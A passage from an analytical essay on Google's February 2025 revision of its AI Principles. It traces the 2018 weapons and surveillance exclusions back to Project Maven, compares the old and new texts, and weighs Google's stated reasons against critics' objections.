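# Google's February 2025 revision of its AI Principles

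## The 2018 principles and what they ruled out

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles, the rules for its work on artificial intelligence that it had published in June 2018. It dropped the section "AI applications we will not pursue", in which it had promised to stay out of weapons and some kinds of surveillance. How much Google gave up depends on what this exclusion list had ruled out. That has mattered in practice since spring 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

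### Project Maven

The 2018 principles grew out of a dispute over a contract for Project Maven. The US Defense Department set up the project in April 2017 to run machine learning on drone footage, because its analysts could not keep up with millions of hours of video. The software was meant to identify 38 classes of object. The department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports that Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said people and computers would work together to "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

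Google joined in September 2017 through a partner firm, ECS Federal, on terms that barred announcements from naming Google without its consent. Conger and Cameron revealed the work in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. A Google spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive ...". That description and Cukor's can both be true, because labelling a vehicle in an image injures nobody but can speed up a strike on it.

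Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, played down the Maven deal, telling staff that it was worth only $9 million. Internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, and the sales team expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. The team also called Maven "directly related" to a much larger cloud-computing contract that the Pentagon was planning.

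About a dozen employees resigned. Some thought humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, and some wanted Google out of military work altogether. They also told Gizmodo (2018) that executives had become less open with staff about contentious business decisions. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and permanently renounce "warfare technology". On 1 June 2018 Greene gave way on the contract, telling her division that it would lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

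Google's algorithms supported Project Maven in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven. The Maven team kept using the algorithms after Google withdrew, with another firm maintaining them, until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work.

### The text of June 2018

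Six days after Greene's announcement, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the principles, which Google presented as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They opened with seven objectives: AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy by design, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the principles. Under the first objective, Google said it would proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

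The exclusion list came next, with four entries that Google said it would neither design nor deploy.

The first and seemingly broadest of the four exclusions was "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". The word "overall" implied weighing harms against benefits, and the next sentence made this explicit. Where there was "a material risk of harm", Google would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and would add "appropriate safety constraints". The exclusion therefore repeated the benefit-risk test in sterner wording, and Google alone decided whether the benefits were large enough to allow a harmful technology.

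The weapons entry had no such exception. Google ruled out "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Whether a technology was covered therefore depended on what it was mainly for, or what it mainly did once in use. The entry covers missile guidance software but not an army's payroll system, even though the army could not fight for long without it. Maven is harder to classify. Its labels helped analysts find things, some of which might become targets, and people can disagree in good faith about whether that "directly" facilitates injury. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, complained on the day of publication that nobody could tell which weapons the phrase "principal purpose" covered.

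Google promised much less on surveillance than many people remember. It ruled out only "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The Associated Press story included that qualifier, but CBS News ran it under a headline that did not, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google never said which norms it meant, and Kelleher pointed out that the United States was then rewriting many of them. Governments also spy a good deal on foreigners and on their own citizens, so a norm based on what states actually accept might forbid little.

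The last exclusion covered "technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It also depended on purpose. It would rule out software built to pick out members of an ethnic minority for detention, but probably not an ordinary database that a government uses for the same end, because the database's purpose is to store data. The first exclusion might still cover the database, but only through the benefit-risk test.

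After the list, Pichai said that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would keep working with governments and armed forces in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He gave these only as examples. The promise on weapons was narrower than what employees had wanted when they asked Google to stay out of "the business of war".

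Many technologies have both harmless and harmful uses, and for these Google named four factors under its seventh objective:

- the primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt the technology to a harmful one
- whether the technology is unique or generally available
- the scale of its effect
- the nature of Google's own involvement, which might mean offering general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom

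The fourth factor became important later. A general-purpose technology is one that a company makes for many uses and customers, and the less involved Google was in a customer's particular project, the easier the project was to approve. Maven was an early example. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that an unnamed company was taking over the Maven work and would run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. Google had stopped writing the image-recognition software but kept renting computers to the project, and it regarded both decisions as consistent with the principles.

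Google allowed for changes to the principles from the start. In the original post, Pichai wrote of "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". A later, undated edition of Google's *AI Principles* adds a sentence under the four exclusions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." That sentence is not in the original post or in Google's 2019 restatement of the list.

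### How Google applied them

The Associated Press noted in 2018 that Pichai did not say how anyone would hold Google to the principles. The company built an internal review process. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes a "responsible innovation team" of researchers, ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists that assessed projects day to day. A group of senior experts had the authority to decide on launches, and top executives handled the hardest cases. Google reported hundreds of reviews in the first year and described three of them. In the most instructive case, reviewers let researchers publish a paper on efficient speech synthesis but decided against releasing the code or the models, for fear that people would use them to imitate voices. None of the three cases involved a military customer, so they don't show how reviewers interpreted the weapons clause.

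Paresh Dave and Caroline Haskins reported in *Wired* in February 2025 that Google had two review teams, one for consumer products and one for cloud products and customer deals, and that it broke up the consumer team in early 2024 while racing to release generative AI. Former reviewers told the reporters that people inside the company interpreted the principles differently, which is unsurprising given wording as loose as "overall harm" and "accepted norms". They also said that superiors pressed them to put business needs first.

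The best-known case of the principles costing Google money is the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Google dropped out in October 2018, four days before bids were due. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reported that Google also said it would have bid for portions if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers.

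Google's decision not to bid for JEDI is weaker evidence for the force of the principles than it first appears, because the company also lacked certification for some of the work. Conger and Cameron had noted in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services for secret data and Google did not. If the contract had been split up, Google could have chosen work that fit both its principles and its certifications. The principles may well have mattered, then, but nothing in the company's statements shows that they would have stopped a bid by themselves. Aileen Black, one of the executives who had worked on the Maven sale, told an interviewer that Google was still "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several cloud providers, according to Edwards (2018). Critics also asked Google why its principles ruled out JEDI but allowed it to keep developing Dragonfly, a search engine that would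 comply with Chinese censorship.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a joint $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. Google has defended the deal by saying that it is not directed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that Israeli ministries must obey Google's terms of service and its Acceptable Use Policy, the contract terms that restrict what cloud customers may do.

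The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) compares those statements with an overview of the contract on the Israeli government's procurement site. According to the overview, only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies, and the government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogue. The Israeli finance ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they depart from the public ones. At a staff meeting in October 2024, an employee asked Walker how Google was making sure that Nimbus complied with the AI Principles, and he pointed to the terms of service and the Acceptable Use Policy. A Google spokesperson declined to discuss the adjusted terms and repeated that the company had been "very clear" about which rules govern the contract.

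Google's staff had seen the difficulty before the company signed. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from January 2021, which put possible revenue at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. The report warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services and could not restrict what the defence ministry moved onto them. It also warned that the services could facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept had reported in 2022 that Google made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

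None of this proves that Google broke the 2018 principles. The weapons clause hardly applies to a general-purpose cloud, whatever a customer does with it, because the cloud's principal purpose is not to injure people. The "overall harm" clause is more relevant. Its benefit-risk test required Google to estimate the risks, but staff had told the company that after signing it would see very little of what the customer was doing. Google could still make a judgement before the sale, but it would have almost no way of finding out later if that judgement was wrong.

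A later allegation comes closer to the wording of the exclusions. In The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), a former employee accuses Google of breaching its own policies in 2024 by helping a contractor analyse drone video. According to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), Google's cloud division received a support request in July 2024 from an Israel Defense Forces email address for help making Gemini identify objects such as drones and armoured vehicles more reliably. The former employee took the complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Google denies the allegation. If the account is accurate, staff help with a military customer's drone footage would look much more like Maven than like renting out server space.

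### DeepMind's separate commitments

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind, has said that when Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, it agreed not to put DeepMind's technology to military use. As he describes it, this condition was much stricter than the 2018 principles, since it would have excluded the cybersecurity and training work that Pichai expressly allowed. The condition was part of a private deal, and the public knows of it mainly from accounts like his.

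The second promise was public and much narrower. In July 2018, a month after the principles appeared, DeepMind and its founders signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. The pledge was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. Signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using these weapons, or to support others who did. DeepMind signed as an organisation, while Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, signed in his own name. The pledge does not cover a system like Maven, in which a person reviews what the software finds. Neither promise was part of the AI Principles, so the February 2025 revision did not in itself cancel either.

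## What the 2025 text changed and what it kept

### The announcement

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis announced the new principles on 4 February 2025 in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They first discussed the company's annual progress report and its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for handling dangerous abilities in its most powerful models. They then wrote that Google was "updating our own AI Principles to focus on three core tenets", described the tenets and linked to the full text. They mentioned that Google had first published principles in 2018, but not that these had included a list of things it would not do. Google also added a note to Pichai's 2018 post, directing readers to the current version.

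Journalists worked out what was missing by comparing the new page with the old one. For *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Bloomberg's Love, Solon and Alba (2025) relied on screenshots that still showed the section "AI applications we will not pursue". Google answered requests for comment from Bloomberg and Agence France-Presse by sending its blog post. Google had told the public that its principles were changing, but the post did not mention the earlier promises, as Agence France-Presse's story in Fortune (2025) pointed out, so people needed a copy of the old text to find out what had changed.

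The deleted section never prohibited military use, and Pichai had said in 2018 that Google would keep working with armed forces. Some coverage overstated what was removed. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) described the section as one that "prohibited military use".

### Exclusions and the benefit-risk test

Once a reviewer decides that a project falls under an exclusion, they must reject it, however large its benefits. A benefit-risk test instead requires reviewers to estimate each project's benefits and risks before deciding, and a large enough benefit can justify almost any project.

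Deleting an exclusion therefore changes the outcome only for projects that the old list covered and whose benefits, in Google's view, substantially outweigh their risks. For example, Google would turn down a weapon under either text if it thought the weapon did more harm than good, but the 2025 text allows it to build one whose benefits it thinks substantially outweigh the risks.

There is a serious case for that freedom, because a country under invasion may badly need better weapons, and an exclusion stops a company from helping, however just the defence. But outsiders can check an exclusion much more easily than a benefit-risk test. Anyone who learned that Google was building missile guidance software could have accused it of breaking its 2018 promise. To show that Google had misapplied a benefit-risk test, they would need its estimates, and Google could still reply that it had weighed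 the same facts differently. An exclusion also guards against self-serving estimates when a lucrative contract is on offer, since the people estimating the benefits work for the company that would earn the money.

### The two texts compared

The old text listed seven objectives and four kinds of application that Google ruled out. The 2025 text has eleven bullet points under three headings, and none of them rules out any application.

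| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides" | Google develops and deploys AI where benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons | Excluded if their principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
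| International law and human rights | Technologies whose purpose contravenes them are excluded | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should align with them |
| Human role | "appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |
| Redress | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal | Feedback mechanisms |
| Google's involvement | Reviewers consider whether the work is general-purpose or custom | No equivalent, though the blog post mentions it |
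| Intellectual property | No mention | Google respects these rights |

Google kept the benefit-risk test almost word for word, dropping "downsides". It moved the test from the objective "Be socially beneficial" to the top of "Bold innovation", alongside commitments to rapid iteration and scientific breakthroughs. The test is now the only condition in the principles on whether Google should build something at all.

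The 2018 entry on "overall harm" was itself a benefit-risk test, so Google gave up little by deleting it. Deleting the weapons and surveillance entries was a bigger change, since neither word appears anywhere in the 2025 principles. Google does promise testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes", but that promise is about how to build a product and doesn't rule out a thoroughly tested weapon that works as its makers intended.

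The revision weakened Google's commitment on international law and human rights but widened its scope. In 2018, Google ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles in these areas. It now says that its oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms should fit "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as well as social responsibility and the goals of its users. It gives no rule for cases in which these conflict, and the goals of a government user can conflict with human rights. The scope is wider because the old exclusion depended on a technology's purpose, so it probably would not have covered the abuse of an ordinary database. Google now applies due diligence across the whole life of a system, including deployment, which should cover what customers do with it.

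"Direction and control" suggests that a person decides what a system does and can stop it. A person can oversee a system that makes its own decisions, perhaps by watching a screen or reviewing a log afterwards. In a weapon, this could be the difference between an officer who orders each strike and one who may intervene if something looks wrong. However, the change of wording should not be given too much weight, because Google qualified both phrases with "appropriate" and did not say in either text whether the human should be its own employee or the customer's.

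The 2025 text is also less specific about protections for people affected by AI systems. In 2018 Google promised opportunities for "relevant explanations, and appeal", as well as notice and consent in its use of data. It also said it would try to avoid unjust effects related to a list of characteristics, including race, nationality and political belief. The 2025 text replaces these commitments with "feedback mechanisms", "promoting privacy and security" and a promise to avoid unfair bias. It adds a commitment to respect intellectual property rights, which is useful to writers and artists whose work could be used as training data but does not address weapons or surveillance.

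The principles also no longer include the old factor about Google's own involvement in a project. Manyika and Hassabis address this only in the blog post, where they write that Google will "take into account" whether work requires bespoke research or relies on widely available technology. They don't say which way this should count, although the obvious reading is that bespoke work calls for more care. The blog post is also firmer about law than the principles are, stating that Google's research and applications will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

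Neither document legally binds Google, but the difference matters inside the company because Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews of AI launches that are "guided by our AI Principles". A reviewer who objects to a custom military project can no longer cite a clause on custom work in those principles, and would have to rely on a sentence in an old blog post.

### What customers still may not do

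Manyika and Hassabis added that Google's product policies and terms of use contain "prohibitions like illegal use of our services". Unlike the principles, which guide Google's own choices, these rules bind customers.

Google's current Acceptable Use Policy forbids cloud customers to engage in or encourage "illegal activity", with examples that include terrorism and "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". Because violence is listed as an example of illegal activity, the clause is most naturally read as not covering lawful force by an army or a police service. Google didn't tighten the clause to make up for the exclusions it removed from the AI Principles. The version in force when the principles changed had the same wording (Google, 2023), and Google lists only two later revisions, in October 2025 and June 2026. The June revision added the rules for Google Maps Platform,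 which contain the policy's only mention of weapons. They forbid Maps customers to use the service to assist in the use of weapons where that would break the law or probably would.

The general terms of service are much stricter. Google (2025) bars customers from "High-Risk Activities", where the use or failure of its services could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage, and gives "weaponry" as an example. It also bars material covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military goods. Google can suspend a customer immediately for breaking either rule. ConductAtlas, a monitoring service that automatically summarises companies' terms, recorded in October 2026 that Google had extended both bans to customers' use of AI agents.

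An army bound by these terms would breach its contract if it ran a weapon on Google's cloud. But the terms don't apply to customers who have signed a separate agreement with Google, and Israel's "adjusted" terms for Project Nimbus show how much a government may be able to negotiate. Google's terms for US government customers have varied too. In one set, Google (2019) wrote that its services "are not intended to be used for High Risk Activities" and that customers who used them for such activities would do so at their own risk, which shifts liability but doesn't prohibit the use. In another set, Google prohibits high-risk use outright.

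People who use Google's generative models must also follow Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). They may not generate content that facilitates violence, or that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Taken literally, the violence rule covers planning a lawful air strike, because it isn't limited to illegal acts. Google also includes this policy in its standard terms for the air-gapped version of its cloud, which runs without an internet connection and so suits customers with secret information. Yet Google may grant exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". This is also a benefit-risk test, but it is laxer than the one in the principles because the benefits must be substantial and outweigh the harms, but need not outweigh them substantially.

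Outsiders can do little to enforce these rules. Google states in its terms of service that they confer no benefits on third parties unless they expressly say so, which would make it hard for someone injured by a customer to rely on them in court. Google can also agree to different terms with a customer it wants to keep. The use policies still restrict ordinary customers considerably, but they cannot replace a promise about what Google itself will build.

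### Three hypothetical cases

The following cases are invented, and the answers are analysis, not decisions by Google.

Suppose an army asks Google to build software that picks out missile targets from drone video, with an officer approving each strike. Under the 2018 principles, Google would have had to refuse, because the software's main purpose is to directly facilitate injury, even with an officer's approval. Under the 2025 principles, Google could accept if it believed that the benefits, such as a shorter war or fewer mistaken strikes on civilians, substantially outweighed the risks, and if it arranged oversight in line with international law, which permits attacks on military targets. Because the software is custom work, the blog post gives a reason for extra scrutiny, but not for automatic refusal. The ban on weaponry in the standard terms wouldn't prevent the work either, because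 a contract for a targeting system would presumably allow targeting.

Now suppose the army buys access to Gemini and uses it to summarise intelligence reports. The result is nearly the same under both texts. Gemini is a general-purpose technology whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so the weapons exclusion would probably not have applied, and Google would have used the benefit-risk test, as it does now.

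The word "probably" is needed because the 2018 text was hard to apply to such a case. Google excluded technologies by their principal purpose "or implementation". If most of the summaries helped officers choose whom to strike, a strict reviewer could have decided that this implementation directly facilitated injury, while a more lenient one could have decided that summarising a report is several steps away from firing a missile. Reviewers would also have had to ask how the army had collected its information, since the surveillance exclusion covered technologies that "gather or use" it. The 2025 revision removed the need to settle these questions. Reviewers may still raise them as risks, but no answer would force Google to decline.

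Face recognition for a border agency is the least clear of the three cases because it depends on how the agency uses it. Airports commonly match travellers' faces to their passport photographs, and Google could have approved that use under either text. But an agency might also want cameras that pick out members of an ethnic minority for detention. The 2018 text ruled this out because the purpose violates human rights. The 2025 principles don't include that ban, but a reviewer who took seriously either the human rights clause or the firmer sentence in the blog post should still reject the project.

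A system that scans crowds in a border town for anyone on a watch list falls between these cases. Many governments would defend it and many human rights lawyers would object, so a reviewer in 2018 would have struggled to say whether it violated "internationally accepted norms". A reviewer now has the equally hard task of estimating whether catching wanted people justifies the loss of privacy for everyone else. People whom the system misidentifies lose the most from the revision, because Google no longer promises them an explanation or an appeal in its principles. The rule against tracking people without consent may not help them either, because it applies to generative AI and a system that only compares faces may not be generative.

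The revision therefore made the largest difference for custom weapons. The 2018 text already gave Google wide discretion over general-purpose tools and most surveillance.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis has argued more than once that the revision was less of a break than it looked. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, days after the announcement, he told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed". He said circumstances had changed, with capable models now widely available and Western democratic values under threat. He was confident that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through the trade-offs. He also said that some countries were building lethal autonomous weapons and that he still opposed them, a position the 2025 principles do not state.

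Demis Hassabis went further in spring 2025, in an interview for TIME's annual list of influential people (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Perrigo reminded him that Google had agreed in 2014 not to put DeepMind's technology to military use, and asked whether he had compromised on this for the chance to build artificial general intelligence, AI with all the cognitive abilities of humans. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He said Google had "updated things recently", partly because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume that democratic values would win. He added that Google needed to work with governments, which would also help it work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

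Then he said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental one had always been to weigh benefits against the risk of harm and to require that the benefits be substantially greater, which he called "a high bar". Respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". He said the availability of the technology had changed, because anyone could now use open models such as DeepSeek and Llama for anything. He distinguished this "commoditized technology" from bespoke work, which Google planned to do where it was best in the world, as in cyber defence and biosecurity. He thought the company had a moral duty to help in those areas.

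Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after it signed its Pentagon deal, rejects this account. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he points out that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing changes to the principles, then claimed that nothing about them had changed. "Both statements cannot be true," he writes. Google's own description is closer to Turner's. In the foreword to the 2026 progress report, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, wrote of "our AI Principles, which we updated last year".

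Part of what Hassabis said is accurate. Both texts include the benefit-risk test in nearly the same words, and the 2025 text still mentions international law and human rights, though no longer as grounds for ruling anything out. His statement about values and intent is harder to assess because it concerns what Google's leaders want, which comparing the documents can't settle.

He could also defend the stronger claim by treating the exclusions as results of the benefit-risk test. On this view, Google judged in 2018 that AI weapons would never be worth the risk, and by 2025 it had changed its mind about the facts while applying the same principle. This position is coherent, and Google had left itself room to revise the list, but the position doesn't fit how Google wrote the list. Google introduced the exclusions as applying "in addition to the above objectives", which included the benefit-risk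 test. It allowed benefits to outweigh risks in the entry on overall harm but not in the entry on weapons. Turner is also right about the text, because Google wrote in the opening paragraph that its AI Principles described, among other things, the "specific application areas we will not pursue".

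## Google's reasons and the objections to each

Manyika and Hassabis described how the world had changed since 2018 and wrote that "with that backdrop" Google was updating its principles. They made four main claims: AI has become a general-purpose technology, shared standards for it now exist, democracies should lead in a global competition, and companies should help governments with national security. They did not mention the removal of the exclusion list, and all four claims could be true without giving Google a reason to drop its promise on weapons.

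### AI as a general-purpose technology

In 2018 reviewers could usually tell what an AI system was for. Maven's software labelled objects in drone video, and people could argue about whether that was acceptable. Gemini has no single purpose. It drafts school essays and summarises intelligence reports, and customers find many of its uses after Google has sold it. A list of applications to avoid suits a company that builds applications better than one that sells a platform. Refusing a customer also achieves less than it did, because an army that Google turns away can go elsewhere. Hassabis told Axios that there are "tons of models available".

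But the exclusions were based on a technology's purpose, and the weapons clause barely restricted a general-purpose model like Gemini. A company can sell such a model to everyone and still refuse to build weapons.

Google could reply that the clause also covered a technology's main "implementation", which customers decide when the technology is a platform. To honour that part of the clause, Google would have had to monitor what armies did with its models, sometimes on networks it couldn't see. This difficulty is real, and it made the spread of general-purpose AI a good reason to amend the list but not to delete it, because Google could have kept the promise for custom work only. The custom projects that Hassabis favoured, in cyber defence and biosecurity, did not require dropping the weapons clause.

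### Shared standards

Google wrote its AI Principles when few others had written rules for AI. By 2025 the G7, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and several democracies had published frameworks, and Google was using one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for its annual progress report. Unlike a company's own list, a common standard lets outsiders compare the firms that follow it, and no firm can change it alone.

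None of the three bodies' frameworks sets binding limits on military use of AI. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is voluntary. NIST's framework is also voluntary, and it describes how to identify and manage risks but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Under ISO's standard for managing AI, an auditor can certify that a company has a process for handling risks, but the company still chooses its products.

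The European Union's AI Act binds companies and bans live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. But it excludes military applications, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) points out. The centre adds that humanitarian law still governs any use of force. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid undue collateral damage, and the centre doubts that current AI models are reliable enough to comply. However, these rules mainly address the people who fight and give suppliers little guidance on which contracts to turn down.

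Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* argued that "voluntary guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law". The group cited the revision as evidence, since a leading company had suddenly abandoned its self-imposed limits. Anna Bacciarelli, the group's senior AI researcher, made the same point in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* and called the decision "unilateral".

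This argument counts against the 2018 list too, because that was also voluntary. Human Rights Watch can accept this, since it wants legislation and would rather companies kept their own limits until then. Google could answer that legislation takes years and that common risk-management methods are useful in the meantime. Those methods are useful, but a company can follow NIST's and also keep a list of things it won't build.

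### Democracies and competition

Google's supporters made the third argument more forcefully than Google did. Andrew Ng, who founded the company's Google Brain research group, told an audience of veterans that week that he was "very glad" of the change, according to TechCrunch's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*. He said he had never understood the Maven protesters, and asked how an American company could refuse to help soldiers who were willing to shed blood to protect everyone else. He expected AI drones to "completely revolutionize the battlefield" and thought American safety depended on keeping up with China.

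*Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, in Ng's newsletter, made the case more carefully. It argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves, and that people who live in them have a responsibility to support those who take risks on their behalf. Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir had done the work that Google would not, and refusing to engage "doesn't make the risks go away". The war in Ukraine gave this argument some support. In January 2025, British MPs argued that the war had shown AI "offers serious military advantage on the battlefield", the BBC reported. If they were right, a boycott by the best laboratories in free countries would mostly weaken those countries.

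Google has since put the claim more strongly. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that democracies "should" lead, but Google's *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026), a paper on digital resilience and defence, says they "must" lead.

Human Rights Watch predicted a "race to the bottom", in which each company relaxes its limits because its rivals have. They could all end up with no limits, even if each would have preferred to keep some. Their contracts would then lack the respect for human rights that was supposed to justify a democratic lead in AI. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all loosened their military rules in the year before Google did, which fits the prediction. But the race is not inevitable, because Anthropic later refused Pentagon terms that Google accepted.

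Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, accepts Google's entire worldview for the sake of argument, including the claim that authoritarian states will win unless the United States adopts autonomous weapons. He argues that Google still need not give the Pentagon whatever it asks for, because a company can serve democracies and refuse some uses. While at Google, he drafted contract terms to show how a company could do this. The terms allowed logistics, research and defences against incoming munitions. They prohibited systems that select and engage targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and AI that turns bulk data into profiles of people who aren't under investigation.

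A government may want everything or nothing, and Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He thinks Google should then have walked away. How much that would have harmed the United States depends on Google's first claim, that good models are a commodity. If they are, the Pentagon could have replaced Gemini without much trouble. If it could not have, Gemini is not a commodity, and Google's refusal would have made a difference. Google can argue that refusing would have been futile or that it would have harmed the country, but each argument weakens the other.

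### National security and elected governments

Manyika and Hassabis's fourth claim is that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". It can rest on the respectable principle that a government should decide how a country uses force, because voters can remove it and courts can restrain it. Nobody elected Google's executives or the employees who signed the Maven letter. If the few companies that make the best models all withheld them from governments, they would in effect be making defence policy.

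Walker had set out the practical side of this on 29 January, six days before the revision, in Google's *AI and the future of national security*. He urged the US government to streamline procurement so that agencies, including the military and the intelligence services, could adopt AI. He suggested that the new Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, could do the preparatory work. He also called for trade policies that helped American firms outcompete China and for closer cooperation on cyber defence, but not for rules on what armed forces may do with AI.

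The Guardian reported that Walker defended the revision at an all-staff meeting on 12 February. Asked why Google had removed the prohibitions, he said that a lot had changed since 2018 and that it would be "good for society" for Google to take part in evolving geopolitical discussions. He said that some of the strict prohibitions no longer suited the company's more nuanced conversations, but that Google would still require benefits to substantially outweigh risks. His explanation was more candid than the blog post, since he acknowledged that there had been prohibitions and that Google found them inconvenient. But Google could have joined discussions about defence without being free to build weapons.

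Leaving the limits to governments works only where governments have set some. Where the law sets few limits, a company that defers to it is largely deferring to the officials who are buying its product. The US Congress had passed no general statute on how the armed forces may use AI. The main American rule on autonomous weapons was a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons. Turner adds that legislators did not write surveillance law with AI in mind, so it permits a good deal of mass analysis.

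Google's defenders could say that Congress's silence is also a democratic choice, and that a company should not fill the gap. Turner's draft partly answers this by making the limits a stopgap, which Google could retire once Congress passed substantial legislation on the same uses. Google's chief scientist and a review body of senior staff would still decide whether to retire them, which gives the company more power than a strict believer in democratic control would like. But a government can buy elsewhere when one company declines a contract.

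### Did Google want the contracts?

Many critics thought the four claims were a cover for a simpler motive. No Tech For Apartheid, a group of workers campaigning against Project Nimbus, wrote in *Google Goes Mask-Off* (11 February 2025) that executives wanted "lucrative military contracts". The group said that the Defense Department accounted for 90% of the value of government contracts involving AI, and asked what other reason there could be for the change.

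The group's best evidence was Google's decision, in the same week, to cut back its diversity programmes. According to No Tech For Apartheid, Fiona Cicconi, Google's head of personnel, told staff that this would protect government contracts from "risk". Melonie Parker, formerly Google's head of diversity, also told the all-staff meeting that Google, as a federal contractor, was reviewing its programmes in response to President Trump's executive orders. So Google was changing at least one policy that week with its government business in mind. This makes it reasonable to suspect that Google changed the AI Principles for the same reason, but does not prove it.

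The timing also looked bad. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration weeks earlier. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the exclusion list was still in place on 30 January, ten days after the inauguration and one day after Walker's post. According to VentureBeat, Google maintained that the changes had been long in development.

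Google's account is believable, because its rivals had moved before Trump took office:

- **OpenAI** banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted the phrase without an announcement, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). It kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons". A spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.
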